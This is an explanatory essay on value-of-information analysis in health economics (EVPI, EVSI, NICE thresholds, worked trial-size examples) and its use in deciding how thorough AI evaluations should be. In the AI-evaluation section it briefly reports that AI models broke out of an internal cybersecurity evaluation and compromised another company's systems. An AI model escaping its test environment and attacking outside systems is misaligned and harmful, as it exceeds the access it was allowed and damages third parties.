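# Value-of-information analysis from health economics and the design of AI evaluations

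## What is value-of-information analysis, and why might AI evaluators want it?

Value-of-information (VOI) analysis is a method for calculating, before anyone runs a study, how much the study would be worth to someone making a decision. Statisticians and engineers developed it in the 1960s. Health economists later adopted it, largely to judge whether a proposed clinical trial would be worth its cost. The result is an amount of money or healthy life that a research funder can compare with the cost of the study.

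People who test artificial intelligence models face a similar problem. An AI evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. Almost any evaluation could be larger, more realistic or more thorough. The testers could try another thousand prompts, give the model better tools, or replace a written exam with a trial in a working laboratory. These changes take money and time, and a finished model may have to wait for release, so the testers need to judge when the extra effort is worthwhile.

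### Information and decisions

The same reasoning applies to buying a used car. Suppose the seller wants £6,000. The car is worth £7,000 to the buyer if the gearbox is sound and £4,000 if it is failing, so she would either gain £1,000 or lose £2,000. From the car's age and the way it drives, she estimates a 20% chance that the gearbox is failing. The expected value of buying, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £2,000 = £400. Walking away gains her nothing, so she should buy, given what she knows now.

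A mechanic who is never wrong offers to inspect the gearbox for £150. A clean report would change nothing, because the buyer was going to buy anyway. A bad report would save her £2,000, and she thinks the probability of one is 20%, so the inspection is worth 0.2 × £2,000 = £400 before the fee, and she should pay for it. If she had put the chance of a failing gearbox at 2%, the inspection would have been worth only £40, and she should have skipped it. At 90%, she would walk away by default, and the inspection could help only by revealing a good gearbox. Buying the car would then gain her £1,000, so the inspection is worth 0.1 × £1,000 = £100, which is also less than the fee. With these numbers, the inspection is worth more than its fee only if her estimate is between 7.5% and 85%.

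Economists who study how firms adopt new technology found the same pattern. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* (Cipriano and Weber, 2017) describes an early model in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper limit, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower limit, and pays for more information only when the benefit is between the two.

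Information therefore has decision value only if some possible result would change what the person does. The buyer may have no idea whether the radio works, but if a broken radio would not change her decision, checking it is worth nothing for this purchase. The gearbox inspection would also be worth nothing if she needed a car tonight and this was the only one for sale. Before subtracting its cost, the value of information is never negative because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, a decision-maker can always ignore a signal and do what she would have done anyway. The paper adds that the calculated value assumes she uses the signal as well as possible, so it is an upper limit for anyone who uses it badly.

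The 20% is the buyer's prior, the probability they assigned before seeing new evidence. Nobody measured it, and another buyer might have said 10%, which would halve the value of the inspection. Anyone who uses VOI has to accept this subjectivity. According to *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, decision theory allows subjective probabilities and prior beliefs, while evidence-based medicine allows neither.

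The £400 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), because it assumes the mechanic is never wrong. Real mechanics make mistakes, so health economists also calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the expected value of the information from a fallible study. To get the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), they total the EVSI over everyone affected and subtract the study's full cost.

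### Putting health and money in one unit

The car buyer could count everything in pounds, but a health service spends pounds to get health, so it needs an exchange rate between the two. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) applies one when it advises on what the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. Its advice has legal force when it takes the form of a technology appraisal, a formal assessment of a medicine or other treatment. If an appraisal recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has three months to fund it (NICE, 2022).

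NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains the scoring in a 2026 briefing. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and an algorithm that reflects the public's preferences turns their answers into a score. Full health scores 1, a state as bad as being dead scores 0, and worse states score below 0. The briefing gives the example of Helen, a 55-year-old who would live three more years at a score of 0.61 without treatment, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02 QALYs.

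NICE decides whether such a gain is worth the money by dividing the extra cost of the treatment by the extra QALYs and comparing the result with a cost-effectiveness threshold. For technology appraisals the threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE did not change the much higher range for treatments of very rare diseases, which is £100,000 to £300,000.

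Suppose Helen's treatment costs £100,000 more than her existing care. That comes to about £33,100 per QALY, which is above the old range and inside the new one. Health economists often express the same comparison as a net benefit, which puts all the gains and losses of an option in one unit:

net benefit = (QALYs gained × threshold) − extra cost

At £30,000 per QALY the treatment has a net benefit of £90,600 − £100,000 = −£9,400. At £35,000 it is £105,700 − £100,000 = £5,700. An analyst can also divide the cost by the threshold and state the net benefit in QALYs. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* notes that comparing a cost per QALY with a threshold is mathematically equivalent to calculating net health benefit. The net-benefit form is much more convenient for VOI because the analyst can average it over all the ways an uncertain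 treatment might turn out, as the car buyer averaged her gain and her loss.

The threshold represents what the money would otherwise have done, because any recommendation, as NICE explains, takes funds from care elsewhere in the health service. If the threshold is too high, an approved treatment can cause other patients to lose more health than its recipients gain. The right level is unsettled, and according to POST, some researchers think NICE's figure lacks a strong empirical basis. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 when it appraises public policy, but that figure estimates what society thinks a QALY is worth, whereas NICE's reflects what the NHS can afford. The 2026 rise was a political decision that the government took as part of a pharmaceuticals arrangement with the United States. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold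 in future and acknowledges concerns about political interference.

A new threshold can change the value of research as well as which treatments the NHS buys. Helen's treatment would have been rejected under the old upper limit, so a further trial would have been valuable because it might have shown that the treatment was better than it looked. The treatment is accepted under the new limit, so a trial is now valuable because it might show that the treatment is worse than it looks.

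### Choosing treatments and choosing research

The main public funder of such research in Britain is the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), and NICE does not pay for that trial. The NIHR decides which new evidence to fund, while NICE decides what to recommend based on the existing evidence. VOI connects the two decisions because the value of the research the NIHR funds depends on what NICE, or someone in a similar position, would do differently afterwards. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues explain that a health service should care because, when the budget is fixed, wrong choices made under uncertainty leave patients in worse health, and new evidence can prevent some of that loss.

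Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) work through a numerical example in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. They measure health lost in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), so a programme's benefit is counted in DALYs averted rather than QALYs gained. A health programme costs $450,000. Spent elsewhere, that money would avert 1,500 DALYs, at $300 each. The programme's benefit depends on the share of patients who respond to treatment. The best estimate is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%. Averaged over that uncertainty, the programme averts 1,868 DALYs, 368 more than the money would avert elsewhere, so the ministry should fund it.

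A study of the response rate could change that decision only if it found a rate below about 7%, the "trigger" below which the programme does less good than the alternative use of the money. For each possible rate below the trigger, Woods and colleagues multiply the loss that the ministry would avoid by the probability of that rate. The results add up to 59 DALYs. At $300 per DALY, a funder should pay at most about $17,800 for the study, even if it would remove all doubt about the response rate. The conversion assumes that research money could have bought about as much health as money for services. Woods and colleagues admit that this may not hold when the two come from different sources.

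The method can also show that the most valuable study is not the one people would naturally guess. In an analysis of HIV self-testing programmes in Malawi, a study of the programmes' costs was expected to avert 67,000 DALYs. Research on health outcomes was expected to avert 12,000, and only if it ran alongside the programmes without delaying them.

### Where the method came from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out the theory and showed how to calculate in advance what a sample of a given size would be worth to a decision-maker with a stated prior. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With the numbers he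 chose, learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs.

Analysts used such methods in hydrology and radiation safety before they were common in medicine, where *Investing in new technology* (2003) recommended them with "considerable caution" as an improvement on simply saying that more research is needed. Accounts differ on who brought the idea into health economics. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* credits the economist Karl Claxton's work in the late 1990s. Cipriano and Weber trace it to an earlier proposal by Milton Weinstein to set medical research priorities this way, and list several others who worked on the best size for a clinical trial. Claxton's most provocative contribution was probably *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999), which argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected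 net benefit whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and that uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more evidence.

### Evaluating AI models

Some AI evaluations test for misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developers and users did not intend, and others test for dangerous capabilities. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, dangerous-capability tests need to establish how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to causing a particular harm, compared with the tools they already have. A high score on a hard task is not enough to establish this.

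The results can inform several decisions. A developer may retrain the model or restrict who can use it, and a government agency may refuse to buy it. In a simple version of the release decision, the developer chooses between releasing the model with standard safeguards and releasing it with added ones. Like the car buyer, the developer has two options, and which is better depends on an uncertain fact, in this case whether the model is dangerous.

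More effort can change an evaluation's findings. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-step work itself. The laboratory trial came much closer to the actual danger. Whether it was worth running for a given release depends on whether the developer would have chosen different safeguards after seeing the result. Besides using staff time and computing, an evaluation can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

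There is some evidence that AI testing can produce findings faster than developers make decisions based on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) starts from a premise familiar to health economists, that an evaluation has value only through the repairs that depend on it. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every fortnight for five months, but the firm changed the live system only three times. The paper takes this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though it acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if the firm had been saving up changes for a few large updates. If repairs were indeed scarcer, an even more thorough evaluation would have helped the firm little.

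Evaluators have no standard way to settle such questions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026) proposes that if two evaluations are about equally informative on a risk, only the less burdensome one is necessary. Applying this rule requires comparing how informative the evaluations are, and the article concludes that methods for doing so still need research. It also suggests that a single metric is unlikely to be enough, because an evaluation can be informative in several ways. VOI produces a single number, but only for one decision at a time, so an evaluation that teaches researchers a great deal about a model can still have a VOI of zero for the decision whether to release it.

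The mathematics also works outside medicine. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that the method fits any problem that can be stated as a decision under uncertainty. To apply it to the release decision, a developer would need a prior probability that the model is dangerous, the probability of each test result if the model is dangerous and if it is harmless, and a common unit for the harm that safeguards prevent and the usefulness they remove.

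## How are the values of perfect and sample information calculated?

The car buyer had two options and one unknown, so she could calculate the value of an inspection with a single multiplication. A model of a new drug can have a dozen unknowns, and a trial measures only some of them, with error. In both cases, the value of information is the average net benefit of deciding after the information arrives minus the average net benefit of deciding now.

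### The four formulas

Let θ stand for all the uncertain quantities together, d for an option, and NB(d, θ) for the net benefit of that option if the quantities have the values θ. E[ ] means the average over whatever is uncertain inside the brackets, weighted by probability, and "max" means the highest value among the options. Then:

EVPI = E[ max NB(d, θ) ] − max E[ NB(d, θ) ]

In words, this is "the average of the best, minus the best of the averages". For the first term, the analyst finds the best option in each possible state of the world and averages the results. For the second, the analyst averages each option over all the states and takes the highest, which is the expected result of choosing today. A car buyer who knew the state of the gearbox would have an 80% chance of gaining £1,000 and would otherwise gain nothing, for an average of £800. Buying without knowing gains £400 on average,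 so the perfect inspection is worth the difference of £400.

Most studies could never settle everything. Let α stand for the quantities that a study is about, such as the drug's effect but not its long-term cost. A vertical bar means "given":

EVPPI = E[ max E[ NB(d, θ) | α ] ] − max E[ NB(d, θ) ]

For each possible value of α, the analyst averages each option's value over everything still unknown and takes the highest average. The analyst then averages those results over the possible values of α and subtracts the value of deciding today.

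Real studies do not reveal α exactly either. They produce data, X, which depend partly on chance:

EVSI = E[ max E[ NB(d, θ) | X ] ] − max E[ NB(d, θ) ]

To calculate the value of sample information, the analyst takes each result the study might produce, updates the prior, chooses the option that then looks best, and records its expected net benefit. The analyst then averages over all the possible results and subtracts the expected net benefit of deciding today. This calculation needs a sampling model, which gives the assumed probability of each result given the true state of affairs. Without one, the analyst cannot tell how likely a result is or how far it should shift the prior.

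ENBS = (EVSI per person × number of people affected) − cost of the study

The people affected include current and future patients. Nobody knows exactly how many there will be, so *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* advises analysts to try several figures. All four formulas assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who values a gamble at its average outcome.

### Why a study cannot be worth more than perfect information

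For a given decision, EVSI is at most the EVPPI for the quantities studied, and EVPPI is at most EVPI. All three formulas subtract the same second term, so this ordering depends only on their first terms.

Someone who knows all of θ also knows α. She can ignore the rest and choose as she would if she knew only α, so knowing all of θ is worth at least as much to her as knowing α alone.

Comparing EVSI with EVPPI takes one more step, because trial data are not part of α. Suppose she knows α exactly. The sampling model then gives her the probability of every trial result, so she could simulate a trial and act on the result. Simulated results would occur with the same probabilities as real ones, so on average she would do as well as someone who had run the real trial. EVPPI is therefore at least as large as EVSI, and usually larger, because she can use α directly instead of noisy data about it.

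The argument works only if α includes everything the trial would inform. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) builds this into its definitions by assuming that the data provide information about the other quantities only through α. If a trial of a drug's effect also records hospital costs, its EVSI can exceed the EVPPI for the effect alone, so the trial can appear to be worth more than perfect information.

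*voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) uses a toy example to show how much the value of learning a quantity exactly can limit the value of studying it. A treatment's net benefit is its effect minus its cost. The effect has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the cost has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The EVPI is about 0.48. Learning the cost exactly is worth about 0.39, and learning the effect exactly only about 0.08. A study that measures the effect with 10 observations is worth about 0.07, and one with 1,000 observations is worth about 0.08. However large the study of the effect, it can't be worth more than about 0.08, far less than the 0.39 from learning the cost exactly.

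This makes EVPPI useful to calculate first. Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, recommend it for finding which quantities contribute most to uncertainty about the decision, and so which kinds of study to fund. If the EVPPI per patient, multiplied by the number of patients, is below the price of the cheapest possible trial, no trial is worth designing.

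### A trial worked in full

Suppose a health service is choosing between existing care and a new treatment. The service's prior for the new treatment's extra net benefit per patient is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of £200 and a standard deviation of £1,000. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, between −£800 and £1,200. The new treatment is better on average, so the service should adopt it if it has to choose today, but there is a 42% chance that existing care is better.

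For a normal prior, EVPI has an exact formula, which the blog Healthcare Economist sets out. In pounds, it is

EVPI = σ × L(|m| / σ)

where m is the prior mean, σ is the prior standard deviation, and L is the unit normal loss function. To find L(z), take the height of the standard bell curve at z and subtract z times the area under the curve to the right of z. Here z is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The height is 0.391 and the area is 0.421, so L is 0.391 − 0.2 × 0.421 = 0.307, and the EVPI is about £307 per patient.

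The car buyer's reasoning gives the same number. Perfect information would reverse the decision 42% of the time, and each reversal would save £729 on average, which gives £307. The formula uses the absolute value of the prior mean, m, so perfect information about a treatment that looks £200 worse than existing care is also worth £307. The EVPI falls sharply as the prior mean moves away from zero. If the prior mean were £2,000, the EVPI would be only about £8, because the service could already be almost sure of its choice.

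Now suppose researchers run a trial in which they recruit patients in pairs and give the new treatment to one member of each pair. Patients differ in so many other ways that the difference in net benefit within a pair has a standard deviation of £10,000, fifty times the expected advantage of the treatment. One pair therefore provides almost no information, but the average over n pairs has a standard error of £10,000 / √n, which is £1,000 for 100 pairs and £500 for 400.

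After the trial, the service's new estimate is a weighted average of its prior mean and the trial's result:

new estimate = (100 × £200 + n × trial average) / (100 + n)

The 100 is the square of £10,000 / £1,000, and the prior has the same weight as data from 100 pairs of patients. With 400 pairs, the new estimate is £40 plus 0.8 times the trial average, so the service should go back to existing care if the trial average is below −£50.

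Nobody knows the trial average in advance, but the prior and the sampling model together give the probability of each value it might take. The possible new estimates form another bell curve. Its mean is still £200, since a trial cannot be expected to move the estimate in either direction, and its standard deviation is

s = £1,000 × √( n / (n + 100) )

The EVSI is then s × L(£200 / s), which is the EVPI formula with s in place of σ. For 400 pairs, s is £894 and L is 0.297, so the EVSI is about £266 per patient. As n grows, s approaches £1,000 and the EVSI approaches £307. This example has only one unknown, so EVPPI and EVPI are the same.

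The last step is to account for the number of patients and the cost. Suppose the decision affects 10,000 future patients, and the trial costs £500,000 to set up plus £2,000 per pair.

| Pairs | Spread of new estimates (s) | EVSI per patient | EVSI for 10,000 patients | Cost of trial | ENBS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | £707 | £193 | £1.93m | £0.70m | £1.23m |
| 400 | £894 | £266 | £2.66m | £1.30m | £1.36m |
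| 900 | £949 | £287 | £2.87m | £2.30m | £0.57m |

The 400-pair trial is the best of these three. The 900-pair trial is more informative, but its extra 500 pairs cost £1 million and add only about £210,000 of value. The best size overall is about 240 pairs, with an ENBS of £1.47 million. One more pair costs £2,000 and adds about £6,800 of value at 100 pairs, but only about £870 at 400 pairs. Any trial with between about 150 and 365 pairs has an ENBS within 5% of the maximum.

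Small trials do well here because they are almost as likely to reverse the decision as perfect information is. The chance of a reversal is 39% with 100 pairs and 42% with perfect information. But some of the trial's reversals will be mistakes, so the average gain per reversal is about £497, compared with £729 for perfect information.

The best trial size depends heavily on how many people the decision affects. With 3,000 future patients, none of the three trials would be worth its cost. With 100,000, the trial with 900 pairs would be the best of the three, with an ENBS of about £26.4 million. The example leaves out the patients who need treatment while the trial is running, and it gives a patient treated in ten years the same weight as one treated tomorrow.

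### Realistic models

The formula for the illustrative trial is short because there is only one unknown and all the distributions are normal. Heath and colleagues note that this is rare, since net benefit is usually a complicated function of many inputs. Analysts therefore usually estimate the value of information by simulation.

EVPI is easy to simulate. A computer draws a set of values for the unknowns from the prior, runs the model, and records the net benefit of each option as one row of a table. After a few thousand rows, the analyst takes the highest figure in each row, averages these figures, and subtracts the highest column average. Most health economists already have such a table from probabilistic sensitivity analysis, which various jurisdictions require. This analysis checks how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its conclusions.

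EVSI is harder, because the analyst has to work out what the decision-maker would believe after every possible trial. The most direct method is nested simulation:

1. Draw one set of "true" values from the prior.
2. Use the sampling model to simulate the data that a trial would produce if those values were true.
3. Update the prior with the simulated data.
4. Draw thousands of new sets of values from the updated distribution and run the model on each.
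5. Average the net benefit of each option and record the highest average.
6. Go back to the first step, thousands of times.

With 1,000 simulated trials and 1,000 model runs for each, this takes a million runs, and the analyst may have to repeat the calculation for other trial sizes. To get a reliable benchmark, Heath and colleagues used 100,000 of each, or 10 billion runs. This took 42 days of computing time for a simple model of chemotherapy side effects and 155 days for a model of chronic pain. They did not attempt it for a third model, of bowel cancer screening. *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013) reported that these difficulties had restricted EVSI to a small number of published examples.

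Strong and colleagues proposed replacing the inner loop with a regression. For each row of the analyst's existing table, the computer simulates one trial and reduces its data to a summary, such as the average difference between the two groups. The analyst then plots net benefit against the summary and fits a curve through the widely scattered points. For each value of the summary, the curve estimates the average net benefit across the simulated worlds where the trial gave that value. This is the net benefit a decision-maker should expect after seeing the result, which the inner loop was used to calculate. In the illustrative trial with 400 pairs, the fitted curve would be the straight line given earlier, £40 plus 0.8 times the trial average.

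Moment matching, which Anna Heath and her collaborators developed, keeps the inner loop but runs it far fewer times. The analyst first simulates how the expected net benefit would vary if α became known exactly. It would vary less after a real trial. To find out how much less, the analyst runs the nested procedure for 30 to 50 simulated trials and measures how much uncertainty remains after each. In the illustrative trial, the prior variance is 1,000,000 and the variance remaining after 400 pairs is 200,000, so the expected net benefit after the trial must have a variance of 800,000, or a standard deviation of £894. The analyst shrinks the perfect-information values towards their mean until they have this standard deviation, then calculates the EVSI from them.

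Heath and colleagues tested two other shortcuts. Nicolas Menzies's method reuses the existing simulations and gives more weight to those that make the simulated trial data more likely. A method by Hawre Jalal and Fernando Alarid-Escudero estimates how many trial participants the prior is worth, like the 100 pairs above, and scales the results accordingly.

On the chemotherapy model, all four methods took between 1.5 and 7.5 minutes to produce answers close to the 42-day benchmark. No method was fastest on every model. Moment matching took 1.5 minutes on the chemotherapy model but more than eight hours on the bowel cancer model, which is slow and had to be rerun 250,000 times. Jalal and Alarid-Escudero's method took seven minutes on the bowel cancer model.

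The shortcuts can also fail without warning. In the chronic pain model, summarising the trial data by their mean and variance, a natural-looking choice, gave an incorrect EVSI. Menzies's method failed for the largest bowel cancer study, with 1,500 participants, because the probability of any particular dataset became too close to zero. Analysts can catch some of these errors by checking whether the EVSI is above the EVPPI or falls as the trial gets bigger, since neither can happen in a correct calculation.

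The sampling model has to describe the trial researchers would really run, including its flaws. In the chronic pain example, Heath and colleagues assumed that only 68.7% of patients would return their questionnaires, the rate in an earlier survey. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) also allows for missing results, in a simulated trial of chemotherapy side effects. It uses multiple imputation, which replaces each missing result with several plausible ones, and also calculates the EVSI with no data missing.

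Free software can now do most of these calculations. Jackson's package voi, for the statistical language R, calculates all four measures and accompanies a 2024 textbook, *Value of Information for Health Economic Evaluations*. SAVI, the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information tool, runs in a web browser and needs no programming. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used SAVI to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. The researchers simulated 3,000 sets of inputs for an existing diabetes model and 3,000 results for each trial design, then used SAVI to fit the regressions. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (2020), a report by a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, gives guidance on which methods suit which problems.

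### The chemotherapy model

The chemotherapy model has become a standard test for new methods. Anna Heath and Gianluca Baio extended this fictitious model to its present form for *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017). It compares two drugs that work equally well against the cancer. The established drug costs £110 per patient, and the new one costs £420 but causes side effects less often. In the version that Heath and colleagues tested, patients with side effects start at home, and each day for 15 days they may recover or go into hospital, where they may also die. The model has 14 uncertain inputs.

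The proposed trial gives each drug to 150 patients. It records how many have side effects, how many of those are hospitalized, how many die, and how long the others take to recover. Each of these outcomes needs its own sampling model. For example, the number of patients with side effects on the established drug follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 150 tosses of a biased coin. Heath and Baio found that perfect information about the quantities this trial measures would account for 90% of the uncertainty in the model.

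Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes the published results: at £20,000 per QALY, the EVPPI for the probabilities of side effects is about £333 per patient, and the EVSI of the trial is about £242. The trial is therefore worth almost three-quarters as much as perfect knowledge of the side effects. Jackson gives an EVPI of about £369 for the version in his package, so the three figures fall in the expected order, with EVPI highest and EVSI lowest. In Iskandar's own version of the model, the EVSI rises from £97 with 20 patients per arm to £243 with 150 and £320 with 2,000, just below its upper limit of £329. All these figures depend on the priors, and Iskandar shows that other defensible priors change them considerably.

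Jackson (2024), in *Plots of Value of Information measures*, uses the model to calculate the ENBS of a trial that informs only the relative risk of side effects. He assumes 46,000 new patients a year for ten years and discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year. The trial costs £5 million to £10 million to set up, plus £28,000 to £42,000 for each pair of patients. At £20,000 per QALY, the best size is about 450 patients per arm, with an ENBS of £84 million, but any size from 250 to 750 per arm gives an ENBS within 5% of that. Jackson suggests that decision-makers might reasonably choose the cheapest trial in this range, and that the exact optimum hardly matters when the costs, number of patients and time horizon are so uncertain.

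The ENBS depends much more on the threshold than on the exact size of the trial. The best trial has an ENBS of £25 million at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, but only £0.4 million at £50,000. Presumably a payer who values a QALY at £50,000 has little reason to doubt that the gentler drug is worth its price, so a trial would rarely change the decision.

### Does statistical significance matter?

None of these calculations involves a significance test. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments were equally good. Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that significance has no bearing on which treatment a health service should adopt. The service has to give patients one treatment or the other, and keeping the old one until the evidence for the new one is significant harms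 patients if the new one is better. He concluded that the service should adopt the treatment with the higher expected net benefit and decide separately whether to do more research.

Suppose the illustrative trial with 400 pairs finds that the new treatment is better by £600 per patient, with a standard error of £500. The p-value is about 0.23, which is far from statistically significant. But the service's new estimate is £520 per patient in favour of the new treatment, with an 88% chance that it is better. Rejecting the treatment for lack of significance would give up an expected £5.2 million across 10,000 patients.

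An analyst can also calculate the loss before the trial starts. A service that adopts the treatment only if the result is significant needs a trial average above £980. That rule yields a net benefit of £328 per patient, averaged over all the results the trial might produce, compared with £466 under Claxton's rule. Over 10,000 patients the difference is about £1.4 million, slightly more than the trial costs.

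The paper is still controversial. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post explaining the argument to statisticians, calls it "notorious". The most important practical reply is that the two decisions are often not separate. Once a health service has adopted a treatment, patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the service may have bought equipment that it cannot resell. Suppose that 2,000 patients need treatment while the trial with 400 pairs is running, and that adopting the new treatment now would make the trial impossible. Immediate adoption would gain those patients an expected £400,000 but lose the trial's ENBS of £1.36 million, so the service should wait, even though the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit. This is a serious correction to the simple rule, but the corrected decision is still based on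 a VOI calculation and does not use the p-value.

Another objection is that Claxton's rule makes no allowance for aversion to risk. Most people would accept less than £500 for certain in place of a gamble worth £500 on average, and a health service might likewise want some protection against a bad choice. The objection is fairly weak for a body like NICE, which makes so many decisions that good and bad luck will largely cancel out. It is stronger for a single decision that could go so badly that nothing else would make up for it.

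Significance tests may also offer some defence against manipulation. A company that runs several trials and publishes only the best can make a useless drug look good on average, and a fixed 5% rule makes this harder. But the protection is crude, and an analyst who suspects selective publication can account for that in the sampling model instead.

Finally, doctors may not change what they prescribe until a result is statistically significant, even if the expected net benefit favours changing. VOI calculations typically assume that everyone follows the new recommendation at once. If only half of the patients who should go back to existing care did so, the trial with 400 pairs would be worth £133 per patient instead of £266, and its ENBS would fall from £1.36 million to about £29,000. If a larger trial would persuade more doctors, that is a reason to run one, and the analyst should include it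 in the calculation.

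## How have NICE and British research funders used the method?

During an appraisal, NICE's committees find out which uncertainties could reverse their decision, but NICE does not fund the research that might settle them. A 2003 strategy document gave NICE's research and development committee the job of promoting the most important questions to organisations that could fund research, such as the Medical Research Council (MRC), the Wellcome Trust and the NHS's own research programme. A VOI calculation made for NICE could therefore lead to a trial only if one of these funders found it convincing.

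### The two pilots

Economists at the University of York first tried the method with a funder, the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions trials and reviews and is now part of the NIHR. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory and value of information analysis* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) examined whether analysts could finish the calculations in time to help the programme choose its topics. *Using value of information analysis to inform publicly funded research priorities* (Ginnelly, Claxton and Sculpher, 2005) applied the method to a question the programme was already considering, about long-term, low-dose antibacterial treatment.

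The pilot for NICE came out a year after the first pilot. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) reanalysed six topics from recent NICE assessments by teams at York and Sheffield. For each topic, they calculated the EVPI for all the relevant patients in England and Wales, then looked for the quantities that accounted for most of it.

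| Topic | EVPI | Most valuable things to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopidogrel and dipyridamole, to prevent further strokes and heart attacks | £865m for stroke patients, £710m for heart attack patients | Effects on the risk of death |
| Glycoprotein IIb/IIIa drugs for acute coronary syndrome | £171m | Effects on the risk of death |
| Drugs for multiple sclerosis | £86.2m | Effects of two of the drugs on progression, and the cost of care |
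| Antiviral drugs for influenza in healthy adults | £66.7m | Quality of life during influenza |
| Screening for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease | £6.2m or £15.3m, depending on patients' eyesight at the start | Quality of life with and without treatment |
| Liquid-based cytology for cervical screening | £2.8m or £20m, depending on the scenario | How often the test clears healthy women |

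Some of these results contradicted the obvious research plan. For influenza, learning how much the illness reduces quality of life was worth up to £44.3 million, and researchers could presumably measure that by surveying patients, without randomising anybody. Another trial of whether the drugs relieve symptoms, which might have been the natural next step, was worth at most £430,000 for oseltamivir and £230,000 for amantadine, and nothing for zanamivir. For the eye disease, the value lay mainly in finding out how much treatment improved patients' lives, although the earlier research recommendation concerned screening.

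The figures were also sensitive to modelling decisions. Claxton and colleagues tried three assumptions about how patients who tested their own eyesight would decide to see a specialist. The best choice was the same under all three, but the EVPI for one group of patients ranged from about £6 million to £30.5 million. In the analysis of acute coronary syndrome, leaving out clopidogrel would have underestimated the EVPI, and using only the six-month trial results would have overestimated it. A funder could still have relied on the difference between £2.8 million and £865 million, because a fivefold error would not eliminate it, but the ranking of influenza below multiple sclerosis was much less secure.

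The teams that had done the original assessments gave NICE the results only about five weeks after the projects began. But these teams had unusual expertise, and they already had computer models for which most of the hard work was complete. None of the six models simulated patients one at a time, which would have made the calculations far slower.

NICE's 2004 methods guide mentioned VOI as a possible source of information about research needs, but NICE did not make it compulsory and left it out of the "reference case", the standard analysis it expects in every appraisal. Claxton and colleagues outlined two ways to go further. Assessment teams could calculate VOI during each appraisal, so that the committee had the results when deciding about both treatment and research. Or NICE could order the calculation afterwards, for a few promising research recommendations. The second option would put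 less strain on the few qualified analysts, but the most valuable question might not be among the recommendations chosen.

### Should patients get a treatment while researchers study it?

A high VOI does not tell NICE what should happen to patients before the trial reports. NICE can approve the treatment outright or reject it. It can also approve the treatment while research continues ("approval with research"), or restrict it to patients who take part in a study ("only in research"). In *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) worked out how to choose between these four options. They reviewed NICE's guidance up to January 2010, reanalysed four appraisals, and reduced the decision to a checklist of seven questions:

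1. Is the treatment cost-effective on the present evidence?
2. Would using it involve large costs that the NHS could not recover if it later changed its mind?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile? EVPI and EVPPI help to answer this.
4. Could researchers still do the study after approval?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve over time without a new study? For example, the price may fall.
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
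7. Are the benefits of approving now greater than the costs, including any research that approval would prevent?

An example shows why the second question matters. Suppose a treatment needs a £3 million machine that lasts ten years and serves 1,000 patients a year. The treatment has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it is worth £700 per patient before the cost of the machine, or £7 million over the ten years. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Buying the machine today has an expected net benefit of 0.6 × £7 million − £3 million = £1.2 million, so the treatment is cost-effective on the present evidence.

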